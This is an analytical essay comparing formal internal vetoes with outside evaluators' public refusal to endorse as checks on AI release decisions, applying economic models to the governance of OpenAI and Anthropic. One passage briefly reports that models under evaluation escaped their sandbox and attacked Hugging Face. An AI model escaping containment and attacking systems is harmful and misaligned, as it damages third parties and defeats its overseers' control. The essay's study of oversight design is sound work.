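# Formal veto and public refusal to endorse: which check on an AI release is harder to override

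## The two kinds of check on a release decision

A release decision is an AI developer's decision to make a model available to its own staff, to selected customers or to the public. The developer's leadership, meaning the chief executive and the senior managers who want the release and can order it, usually makes the final decision. An internal officer or an outside evaluator can act as a check on that decision. An internal officer is a person or committee inside the developer, possibly its board, whose job is to judge whether a model is safe to release. Some internal officers have a written power to veto a release. An outside evaluator is an organisation that the developer does not control and that tests its models or reviews its safety arguments. It usually cannot forbid a release, but it can publicly refuse to endorse the model.

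Both checks exist because of the harm that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, might do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But delaying a release loses the company sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, and leadership feels those losses first.

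### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's development and deployment into three stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what it can access. During internal deployment, employees use the model while the company tests its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) and closely monitors its behaviour. During external deployment, people outside the company can use the model, which adds the problem of misuse at scale.

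Staff use already counts as a release, so a check that begins just before the public launch comes late. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argues for an even earlier first check. Developers should have to produce safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI says it is building towards this.

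OpenAI's decision on external deployment starts with evaluations that stand in for dangerous abilities. Threshold scores set in advance indicate when a model may have reached a new tier of risk. In biology and chemistry, for instance, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Staff weigh the results alongside expert attempts to break the safeguards, outside evaluations and other evidence to reach what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment". They then assess how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. If too much remains, OpenAI has committed not to deploy the model without further safeguards. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold.

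A test score alone can't settle a release decision, so whoever makes the holistic judgment holds a good deal of power. But the tests still matter. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The finding raised the safeguards that OpenAI required but did not forbid a release.

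The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which also sets out who decides. In its April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from several functions recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2026) kept the framework as the foundation of its approach in the newer governance document it published in May. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August, so the 2025 division of powers may not last.

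Outside evaluators take part in this process only when the company invites them. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from external experts, who might run their own evaluations, stress-test the safeguards of a model near a new risk tier, or give the Safety Advisory Group a second opinion on a proposed deployment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces a pilot in which four organisations assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises, under protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Evaluators working on site can presumably see more than those testing remotely, but they also work under more rules.

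Six bodies recur in the cases that follow:

- The Safety and Security Committee is the committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board that can require mitigations or halt a release.
- The Responsible Scaling Officer is the person at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, who sees to it that the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on catastrophic risk.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees, without a financial stake in Anthropic, that chooses members of the company's board. Since April, Anthropic (2026) has also let the trustees request outside review of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
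- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.
- Apollo Research is an evaluator best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. It takes part in OpenAI's pilot, as does METR.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models. It is also one of METR's partners and funders.

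### Vetoes, overrides and exits

A formal veto is a written right to stop or delay a release. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, has authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). An advisory role carries only the right to give an opinion. The Safety Advisory Group has such a role under the 2025 framework, because leadership can reject its recommendations.

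An open override is a release against a known objection. If advisers ask for two more weeks of testing and the chief executive launches anyway, the launch breaks no rule, because the advisers only had the power to advise. The same launch against a formal veto would breach the company's own governance rules. A bypass is a release in which the check never operates. For example, leadership might classify a considerably stronger model as a minor update that needs no review, so the committee has nothing to vote on and there is no refusal for anyone to cite.

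In a public exit, an outside evaluator publicly withdraws from evaluating a model or refuses to endorse it. For example, it might announce that it had four days with the model and cannot vouch for it. The exit is silent if the evaluator drops the work without telling anyone outside, or if the developer quietly stops inviting it. Neither term covers employees who resign in protest, which is a different act with different consequences.

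### Exit, voice and authority

Two ideas help in comparing these checks, and the older comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he asked how firms, parties and states learn that they are getting worse. Dissatisfied people can leave, as when a customer switches brands, or stay and try to change things, as when a party member complains at a meeting. Hirschman called the first exit and the second voice. A complaint carries more weight when the speaker could credibly leave, but if leaving is easy, an organisation can lose the people most likely to complain. Hirschman argued that loyalty keeps some of them inside for longer, which gives voice time to work.

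A formal veto is voice backed by a right to block the release. A public refusal to endorse resembles exit, but a departing customer takes money away, while a departing evaluator may take nothing the developer needs in order to launch. The harm to the developer's leadership depends on how the evaluator's audience of regulators, courts, customers, investors, insurers and the developer's own staff responds, and is very small if they do nothing.

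The possibility of exit can also influence leaders when nobody leaves. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* recasts Hirschman's argument as a game in which exit is costly and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy. Voice is also costly, but it earns members a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves. Applied to evaluators, the model gives a reason not to judge their influence by counting public exits. A long record without one is equally consistent with leaders taking care to satisfy the evaluator and with an evaluator who would never leave.

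The second idea comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. The two come apart because of information. In their model a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes projects, each spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. A board of directors and its management are the first pair they list. A principal who has learned enough picks the project she prefers. One who has not accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. The principal's expected payoff is

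u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her own favourite project, E is the probability that she becomes informed, e is the probability that the agent does, α is the fraction of B she can expect from the agent's favourite project, and g(E) is the cost of her investigation. The middle term describes the rubber stamp. With probability (1 − E)·e the agent knows what he wants, the principal does not know enough to object, and the agent has real authority. Take some invented figures: if a committee understands three launches in ten well enough to judge them for itself, and leadership knows its own mind in nine, leadership gets its way unexamined 63 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9), whatever the charter provides.

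The principal investigates more when the stakes are higher and less when she trusts the agent. Overload and urgency both shift control to the agent. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who become involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to approve it. Overruling the agent late also causes a greater loss. If a project is already under way and reversing it would cause a loss of c, the principal will step in only when letting it continue would cause a loss greater than c. A committee is in that position if it first hears of a model after staff have started using it or sales teams have promised it to customers.

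A committee with the power to block a launch may get less informative briefings than a committee without it. Aghion and Tirole find that when an agent and a principal want sufficiently different things, an agent who can be overruled does better to withhold information that would help the principal investigate, whereas one who cannot be overruled loses nothing by sharing it. Briefings could be weakened this way at OpenAI, where company leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major models, though the committee has a second source in the safety and security teams.

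The model fits release decisions only loosely. Its principal can choose among projects, whereas the holder of a veto can only refuse the one proposed. It also assumes that the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing, but a dangerous release could. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that when one of the possible projects would harm her, an ignorant principal can withhold approval until the agent shows her "hard" evidence, meaning evidence she can verify herself, that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. A safety case works in much the same way. An internal officer who refuses approval until somebody produces checkable evidence needs to know much less than one who must find the fault unaided. How much this method helps depends on how much of the safety evidence is hard, and a holistic judgment rests mostly on evidence that can't be verified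 this way.

An outside evaluator usually has no formal authority over a release, but it can have real authority if leadership would rather wait than launch without its endorsement.

### The case for each check

An internal officer can know more about a model than an outsider does. Employees can watch it during training and in staff use, months before outsiders get access, and they know which tests the company dropped or reran. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model before the company announced the committee's new powers in 2024, and OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on later models and on monitoring after release. An insider can also act on facts that nobody should publish, such as the details of a biological test. Most importantly, someone with a formal veto has the authority to block a release without persuading a journalist or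 a regulator, and can settle for a condition, such as another safeguard or a smaller group of customers, when a flat refusal would cause conflict.

That officer, though, often works for the people whose decision is under review. A safety executive may depend on the chief executive for salary and promotion. Board members are further removed, but they still learn much of what they know from management. The best argument for the outside evaluator starts with the fact that leadership can't fire its staff or deny them promotion. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it doesn't depend on any single developer for relevant work. An evaluator can also speak to the public as part of its normal work, while an employee who did so might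 lose their job.

METR's independence is limited because, by its own account, the companies give it access and large amounts of free model use, and an evaluator without access has little to report. The insider's veto has a comparable weakness, since the company wrote the rules behind it and may be able to rewrite them. Leadership can in principle override either check, but the consequences could include broken rules, departing staff, legal exposure or lost trust. The question is which check makes those consequences more severe, and under what conditions.

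## Working out what an override would cost leadership

Leadership has a motive to override a check whenever it expects to gain more from releasing now than it would lose by overriding. Anyone predicting whether leadership will override a check has to roughly estimate both the gain and the loss.

Call the gain G. It is what leadership gets by releasing now instead of doing what the check asks, such as waiting two weeks. Against an internal officer with a formal veto, leadership has three ways to secure that gain. It can override the officer openly, bypass the veto, or replace the officer with someone more agreeable. Each route has an expected cost, which is the chance that consequences follow multiplied by their size. Leadership can choose the cheapest, so the veto holds only if

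min(p₁H₁, p₂H₂, p₃H₃) > G

where p is the chance of consequences, H is their size in dollars, and the subscripts stand for open override, bypass and replacement. It follows that the designer of a veto can waste a lot of effort. A charter might make an open override ruinous, but this does nothing to stop leadership from classifying a new model as a minor update.

An outside evaluator usually has no veto to get round, so leadership only has to decide whether to ignore it. The expected cost of doing so is

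s × a × H

where s is the chance that the evaluator speaks publicly, a is the chance that an audience acts on what it hears, and H is the harm this does to leadership. Because the terms multiply, an evaluator with excellent tests and no audience costs leadership nothing.

H should include only the harm that the override adds. If a model causes a disaster, the developer will face lawsuits whether or not anyone objected beforehand, but an override also lets plaintiffs show that leadership ignored a warning. The chances are leadership's own estimates. If the chief executive wrongly believes that nobody will notice a bypass, the veto won't stop the release, however bad the eventual scandal.

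### A worked example

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to the end of September. That is about $185 million a day. The rest of this example, including the dispute, is invented. Suppose that a new model would add 10 per cent to revenue, or about $18.5 million a day, and that a check delays its release by two weeks. The delay would cost about $259 million in sales, which is the value of G. Suppose also that replacing the officer would cost more than either of the other routes.

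| What leadership does | Chance of consequences (invented) | Harm (invented) | Expected cost | Longest delay the cost would deter leadership from avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the veto openly | 0.9 | $500m | $450m | 24 days |
| Bypasses the veto | 0.3 | $500m | $150m | 8 days |
| Bypasses the veto when discovery is twice as likely | 0.6 | $500m | $300m | 16 days |
| Ignores an evaluator who may stay silent | 0.5 × 0.4 | $800m | $160m | 8 days |
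| Ignores an evaluator who is certain to speak | 1 × 0.4 | $800m | $320m | 17 days |

The veto fails because leadership gains by bypassing it. An open override would cost leadership far more than it stands to gain, but a bypass has an expected cost of only $150 million, which leaves leadership $109 million ahead. Stiffer penalties for open defiance would not change this. The veto would hold if a bypass were more likely to be discovered, for instance because more staff knew which models the officer has to review. Any chance of discovery above about 0.52 would be enough, and doubling the current chance to 0.6 would raise the expected cost of a bypass to $300 million.

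Leadership also ignores the evaluator, at an expected cost of $160 million. If the evaluator were certain to speak, the cost would be $320 million and leadership would wait. Leadership would release the model if the evaluator were less than 81 per cent likely to speak. It would also release the model if the evaluator were certain to speak but the chance of an audience reaction fell from 0.4 to 0.3, because the expected cost would then be $240 million.

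The last column of the table shows that a check strong enough to secure a short delay can be too weak to secure a long one. G grows by $18.5 million with every day of waiting, while the penalty for an override stays roughly the same. The improved veto can secure a two-week delay but not a three-week one. An officer who needs three weeks of tests might therefore do better to ask for two weeks and then for one more. Leadership would weigh only the remaining week, worth about $130 million, when it considered the second request, unless it had expected that request from the start.

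G is hard to estimate. Sales overstate what leadership gains, because serving customers costs money. Nolan gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, as 15 per cent. At that margin, two weeks of extra sales would be worth only about $39 million, and every check in the table would hold. That is probably too low, since by the time of the release the developer has already paid to train the model and each extra sale has to cover little more than the computing needed to serve it. Revenue could also understate G. Customers who leave for a competitor during the delay may not come back, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public just as its quarterly growth slowed from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent. Management might then pay a good deal to avoid a late launch. It is therefore sensible to treat G as a range and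 check whether the cost of the cheapest route falls inside it. It does here, since the veto holds if G is $39 million and fails if it is $259 million. A better estimate of G would therefore help more than a better estimate of what an open override costs.

### When a threat is credible

The evaluator's one-in-two chance of speaking was an assumption. The actual chance depends on what the evaluator would want to do after leadership had ignored the threat to speak. A threat is credible if whoever made it would still prefer to carry it out at that point, which is why game theorists solve such problems backwards from the last move. By then the model has been released, so preventing the release is no longer a reason to speak, however strongly the evaluator felt about the danger.

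For an internal officer who threatens to resign, the condition is

value of a clear conscience and a good name + value of any change that leaving might still bring about > pay and shares given up + influence over later releases given up

The last term creates a problem because an officer who cares about safety above everything else may have the least believable threat to resign. Resigning would leave the next, more capable model to a successor whom leadership chose. Leadership can work this out, and it can also raise the cost of leaving by paying the officer in shares that take years to vest.

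An outside evaluator's threat is credible if

standing and future influence gained by speaking > access, income and legal safety lost by speaking

An evaluator can lose a lot by publicly refusing to endorse a release. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe a developer's models risk legal threats and loss of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that even an auditor who meets formal independence rules might believe that future work depends on favourable findings. Because there are few frontier developers, an auditor that specialises in them will struggle to keep its income from any one client small. However, an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its assessments, and an evaluator that keeps quiet about a bad release could lose that reputation.

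An evaluator has an advantage over an officer, who can resign only once, because it can refuse repeatedly and build a reputation for toughness. McCarty (1997), in *Presidential Reputation and the Veto*, models a president who bargains with a legislature repeatedly and may veto a bill partly to build a reputation. The legislature can foresee this and make more accommodating proposals from the start. Similarly, an evaluator that expects to test twenty more models could accept a loss on one refusal to gain influence over the others. McCarty's model also allows for a honeymoon in which the legislature is accommodating, after which the president's influence declines. If the same holds for evaluators, one whose funding is about to run out has less to gain from a reputation for toughness, and leadership has less to fear from that evaluator.

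### The threat to sell shares

Finance theorists have studied a similar threat. A large shareholder who dislikes a manager's actions may be unable to forbid them but can sell their shares, which traders call the Wall Street walk. In *The “Wall Street Walk” and Shareholder Activism*, Admati and Pfleiderer (2009) asked whether the possibility of a sale could discipline the manager.

Their manager can take an action that benefits him at the shareholders' expense. The large shareholder sees privately what he does and can sell before other investors find out. Sometimes, though, the shareholder has to sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash, and buyers can't tell the two kinds of sale apart. The manager's payoff is

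w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + private benefit

where P₁ is the share price just after the shareholder decides, P₂ is the price once everyone knows the truth, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights that he puts on each.

Some invented figures show how the threat works. A share is worth $100 if the manager behaves and $80 if he doesn't, buyers think the two equally likely, and the shareholder has an unrelated need to sell one time in five. When buyers see a sale, they infer a five-in-six chance of misconduct and pay about $83. When they see no sale, they pay $100. A manager who misbehaves is certain to get a price of about $83, while one who behaves gets about $97 on average, so he will behave if enough of his pay depends on the early price.

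The shareholder's threat to sell is credible because, after misconduct, selling brings $83 for a share worth $80. Buyers pay the extra $3 only because they can't tell whether the shareholder is selling over misconduct or for an unrelated reason. An evaluator that withdraws has no overpriced asset to sell, so its reason to carry out the threat must come from elsewhere, such as its reputation or its funders.

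Admati and Pfleiderer also found that more knowledge doesn't necessarily make the threat more effective. A shareholder who learns that some misconduct did little damage may prefer to keep the shares, and the manager then gets away with it. Similarly, an evaluator with poor access might refuse to endorse a model because it can't tell how serious a flaw is, but with better access it might learn that the flaw is small and say nothing.

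Admati and Pfleiderer found that the threat can even make conduct worse when the problem is a manager's reluctance to do something that shareholders want. Suppose a manager can carry out an unpleasant reform in full view of the market, but only he and the large shareholder know whether it will add $5 or $25 to a $100 share. With no large shareholder, buyers who think the two equally likely pay $115 after any reform. Now suppose there is a large shareholder who sells when the reform is worth only $5, and who again has to sell one time in five regardless. The price after a sale is then about $108. Some managers would accept the unpleasantness for a rise of $15 but not $8, so they drop the reform, and shareholders lose the $5 it would have added.

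Inviting an outside evaluator is a visible reform of this kind. A developer with modest safeguards might improve them this way, but if the evaluator then declines to endorse the model, the developer looks worse than a competitor that never invited anyone. Leadership can avoid that risk by keeping evaluators out. An evaluator that developers fear more could therefore discipline those that already work with it but deter others from inviting it.

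Many large shareholders are funds that manage other people's money. In a later paper, *The Wall Street walk when blockholders compete for flows*, Dasgupta and Piacentino (2015) show that the threat to sell loses credibility when such funds compete for clients, and that managers with more of their own money at stake use it more successfully. Malenko (2012), discussing a draft of the paper, explains why. A good fund avoids badly run companies, so clients see the sale of a large holding as a sign that the fund chose badly, and they may take their money elsewhere. The threat is credible only if the fund's share of the investment's value matters enough compared with what it earns by keeping its clients.

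An evaluator depends on access much as a fund depends on clients' money. If it publicly withdraws from one developer's work, other developers may see it as a difficult partner. This is less of a problem where public refusals are common, because a refusal then doesn't make the evaluator stand out. Malenko raises a similar possibility about funds. In a repeated game, exit might damage a fund's standing less if investors already expected funds to exit, so threats to exit could stay credible or stay empty, depending on what investors expect. He also suggests that a fund without a credible threat might pass its information to other shareholders who have one. An evaluator that depends on access could similarly report to a regulator, if its contract allows that.

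### Persuasion without a threat

Leadership sometimes gives way because an objection is right, and the calculation has so far left this out. An officer might show that the untested model has a 2 per cent chance of causing an incident that would cost the company $10 billion, and that two weeks of tests would prevent it. On these invented figures, releasing now carries an expected loss of $200 million that leadership had not counted. G falls from $259 million to $59 million, so even the bypass, which still costs $150 million, is no longer worth using.

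An adviser with no power can still get its way if it knows more than leadership does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the better-informed agent gets his way without any right to decide. If leadership accepts nine in ten of an advisory group's recommendations, that might be because it fears the group or just because the group knows more.

Persuasion has a limit, however. *Soft Shareholder Activism* (Levit, 2018) models an investor with private information who asks a company's board to change course. The board cares about shareholder value but also prefers the status quo. It agrees willingly only if the benefit to shareholders is greater than β/ω, where β is the strength of its attachment to the status quo and ω is the weight it puts on shareholder value. If the benefit is positive but below that level, the board refuses even with perfect information. The same reasoning applies to a leadership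 that badly wants to launch. If a delay would benefit the company only slightly, honest evidence won't persuade them, and somebody needs leverage over them.

In practice, leverage and persuasion are hard to separate. Levit's board gives way either because the investor convinces it or because it fears a successful public campaign. Private talks work better when the threat of a campaign is credible, because the board then has more reason to listen, and an investor who expects to be heard has more reason to talk before starting a campaign.

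Levit also finds that being able to leave can make an investor more credible. Because the board is biased, the investor is tempted to exaggerate, and the board discounts the investor's claims. An investor who could sell at a good price but stays to argue must believe strongly in the change. The option to leave helps only if the proposed change is risky or public campaigns are ineffective. Otherwise, it mainly tempts the investor to sell. An evaluator with plenty of other work might gain credibility in the same way by staying to press an objection, though it gives up much less by staying than a shareholder does.

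### Why a clean record proves little

A record without overrides is as ambiguous as one without public exits. A developer's leadership may never have overridden its safety committee because the committee approves everything.

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) starts with a model of the US president's veto over legislation in which everyone knows what everyone else wants. Congress proposes a bill, the president signs or vetoes it, and a large enough group of legislators can override a veto. Congress works out which bills would become law and proposes the one it likes best. In this model the president never vetoes anything, yet policy still differs from what Congress would have chosen alone. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the extent of veto power can't be inferred from how often vetoes occur.

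The same model applies to an AI release. Suppose leadership wants to give a new AI system to 100 customers, the officer thinks 30 is the right number, and the system stays unreleased if they can't agree. The officer prefers any number below 60 to no release, since it is closer to 30 than zero is. Leadership proposes 60 and the officer accepts. The officer's veto power has kept the system from 40 customers without being used. Now suppose the board can override the officer and prefers 40 customers. The board would accept up to 80, so leadership proposes 80. The officer would rather have no release than one that large, but doesn't veto it because the board would reverse the veto. The officer's veto has lost much of its force, even though the record still contains no vetoes or overrides.

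Vetoes occur in practice because people misjudge one another, but the override rate is hard to interpret. McCarty and Poole count 1,448 regular presidential vetoes from 1789 to 1992, of which Congress overrode 104, or 7 per cent. They take this as a sign that the veto is effective, but leave open how far it shifts legislation. Presidents can count votes, and one who expects to be overridden has good reason to sign the bill, so the 7 per cent covers only the bills that presidents chose to veto.

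The record is even less complete because some objections are made in private. In 2012 the hedge fund Elliott Management opened talks with the senior managers of BMC Software, and the company responded by adopting a poison pill, a defence that makes a takeover more expensive. Elliott then nominated its own directors and campaigned for a sale. Levit observes that if the talks had succeeded, the fund's influence might have gone unnoticed. A researcher who counted only public campaigns would miss private objections that succeeded.

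A veto can change a proposal before the final decision. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret surveillance requests, had a reputation as a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99 per cent of final applications. Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government often altered or dropped applications after learning that a judge would not approve them. Over three months, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted. Department of Justice figures for 2025 include changes made between the proposed and final applications. The court granted 157 proposed orders, modified 82, and denied 15 in part and 3 in full. It completely refused only about 1 per cent, but 39 per cent of the outcomes differed from the government's original request.

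A developer could keep the same kind of record by logging each release as leadership first proposed it, what the officer or evaluator asked for, and what the company finally released. Walton concedes that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgement call. Leadership could also pad its first proposal with things it was willing to give up. A strong check could also lead leadership to scale back a proposal before submitting it, so the log would show no change. The leadership that asked for 60 customers got exactly what it asked for, and an investigator could find the missing 40 only by talking to the staff who planned the launch before the proposal was written.

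## Checking whether an internal veto can stop a release

Because a veto's record of use reveals little, anyone judging it has to start with the documents that create it. A charter or contract can grant the right to refuse a release, but that right may still be weak if leadership chooses who holds it or decides when it applies. Six questions help find such weaknesses.

- Who appoints and removes the holder? If leadership does, replacing a stubborn officer may be the cheapest way to get a release through. A fixed term helps, as does a rule that only people outside management can end it early.
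- What triggers a review? If the rule covers "major" models, whoever decides which models are major can bypass the veto. A trigger that needs no interpretation, such as any new model that customers will be able to use, is harder to avoid.
- What happens if the holder is silent? With a right of approval, the release waits for a yes. With a right to object, it goes ahead unless the holder says no in time, so an overworked or uninformed holder lets it through.
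- Who supplies the evidence? A holder who sees only leadership's summary can object only to the problems that leadership put in it.
- What staff does the holder have? Somebody has to read the test results, notice what is missing and ask for it, and a part-time director has few hours for that.
- Who outside the company can enforce the right? If nobody can, a leadership that defies the veto has to fear only its own colleagues and whatever the public finds out.

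A veto can still work despite a bad answer to one of these questions. For example, a committee without staff can refuse to approve anything until somebody produces evidence it can check. But leadership can choose how to get around the veto, so the worst answer matters more than the average one.

### OpenAI's right of approval

OpenAI's veto depends partly on commitments to two state governments. In October 2025 the company reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left its nonprofit in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the plan on behalf of the public that the nonprofit exists to serve, agreed not to object in return for these commitments.

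In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit and the corporation would sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security. The memorandum also confirms that the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among the conditions for Delaware's consent.

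The wording about thresholds matters because OpenAI writes its own thresholds. If the committee could object only to models that crossed a threshold, leadership could answer an objection by pointing to a test score, or narrow the veto by raising the threshold. As it is, the committee can refuse a model that passed every test, perhaps because it distrusts the tests.

The word "effective" leaves some doubt about what happens if the committee does nothing. An ordinary approval right would block a release until the committee approved it, whereas a power to halt releases would allow it unless the committee acted. The memorandum ties the right to "current practice" before the reorganisation, which outsiders could not observe. The contract should settle this, and OpenAI has to give California a copy. But OpenAI has not published it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of the company's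 compliance by lawyers and advocates who criticised the reorganisation.

They also point out that OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter. The launch of a far more capable model clearly qualifies, but other cases are open to argument. If OpenAI let an existing model read users' email, one manager might call that a product decision and another a security decision. The committee's right applies only if the second manager's view prevails.

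In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI introduced one review before staff start using a research model and another before the model is released. These fixed stages are a better trigger for review than the word "major", because it is hard to deny that employees have started using a model. A review is a veto only if the reviewer can refuse, so it matters who has that right at each stage. The committee's approval would be most valuable at the first review, when a refusal is least disruptive.

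Even a veto before release can come too late, because models can cause harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's oversight extends to model development, but its clearest power is to stop a launch.

### Who sits on the committee, and what its members can find out

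A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, so the Safety and Security Committee is unlikely to be much more independent than the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain counted ten directors on that board, nine of whom, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the corporation's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee.

The critics also found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, two financial companies that buy OpenAI's services. A customer has its own reasons to want safe models, but its chief executive may also want to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

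OpenAI promised both states that within a year of the reorganisation, a second director would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It had not named one when the critics published their review in September 2026. They counted the directors before OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that month, so the overlap between the two boards may have shrunk since.

The overlap would matter most if leadership wanted to change the committee's members. The memorandum bars the chair from the corporation's board. As long as Kolter is the only director who qualifies, any successor would have to leave that board or join the nonprofit from outside, which makes it harder to replace him quickly. But the memorandum has no rule on removing a chair. OpenAI must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, and a change of members might not count as one.

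Some overlap between the two boards may help the committee. Directors who sit on both know the business, and they can back up the committee's refusal inside the corporation, whose executives answer to them. They also have a legal reason to do so, because on safety and security the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore cannot lawfully cite lost sales as a reason for overriding the committee. A determined director could still argue that those sales serve the mission, for example because humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a less careful competitor.

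The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the corporation's board and that board's committees, and receives whatever safety information the board receives. The chair's access to evidence therefore depends on what management tells the board. If management keeps a failed test from the board, the chair has no automatic right to see it.

The memorandum requires the corporation to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could in principle ask for five engineers to rerun a test, but it would need the full board's support to win a dispute over the request, so the overlap would matter again.

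Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, much of the evidence comes from the Safety Advisory Group, which judges which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Since leadership can reject the group's recommendations, a director on the committee should ask to see each one as the group wrote it, together with leadership's response. A briefing with only the final decision would leave out any disagreement between the group and leadership, which is what the committee most needs to know about.

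The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI later dismissed three safety and alignment employees, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if it is right, the committee has lost some of its best chance of hearing about a problem that management left out of a briefing.

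A committee with its own analysts would depend less on such warnings. The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the hires it announced work mainly on grants and general operations. Taylor testified in May that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

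Aghion and Tirole's model can be used to make a rough estimate of what staff might be worth to the committee. To use invented numbers, if a few analysts raised the share of launches that the committee understands from 30 to 60 per cent, the share in which leadership gets its way unexamined would fall from 63 to 36 per cent. A few analysts would cost little compared with a delayed launch.

OpenAI's arrangement is strongest in outside enforcement. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. If leadership released a model that the committee had refused, California could argue that OpenAI had broken a promise the state had relied on. The nonprofit could also bring a claim under its contract with the corporation, although nearly all its directors would be on both sides of the case.

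California would have to learn of an override before it could act on it. Senior people from the corporation make themselves available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board do so twice a year, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to report each release decision. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review structural changes such as a change of control. An override in January might therefore not come up until March, when millions of people were already using the model. A court could still impose consequences, which makes an open override risky for OpenAI, but probably too late to prevent the release.

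### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic puts its check much closer to leadership. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. After they give their approval, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism.

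The policy is most naturally read as requiring both the chief executive and the officer to agree, which would give the officer a veto. The officer's listed duties support this reading, since they include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and no rule on who appoints or removes the officer, whom it describes as a designated member of staff. Unless another document protects the officer, a chief executive who could not persuade the officer might be able to replace them.

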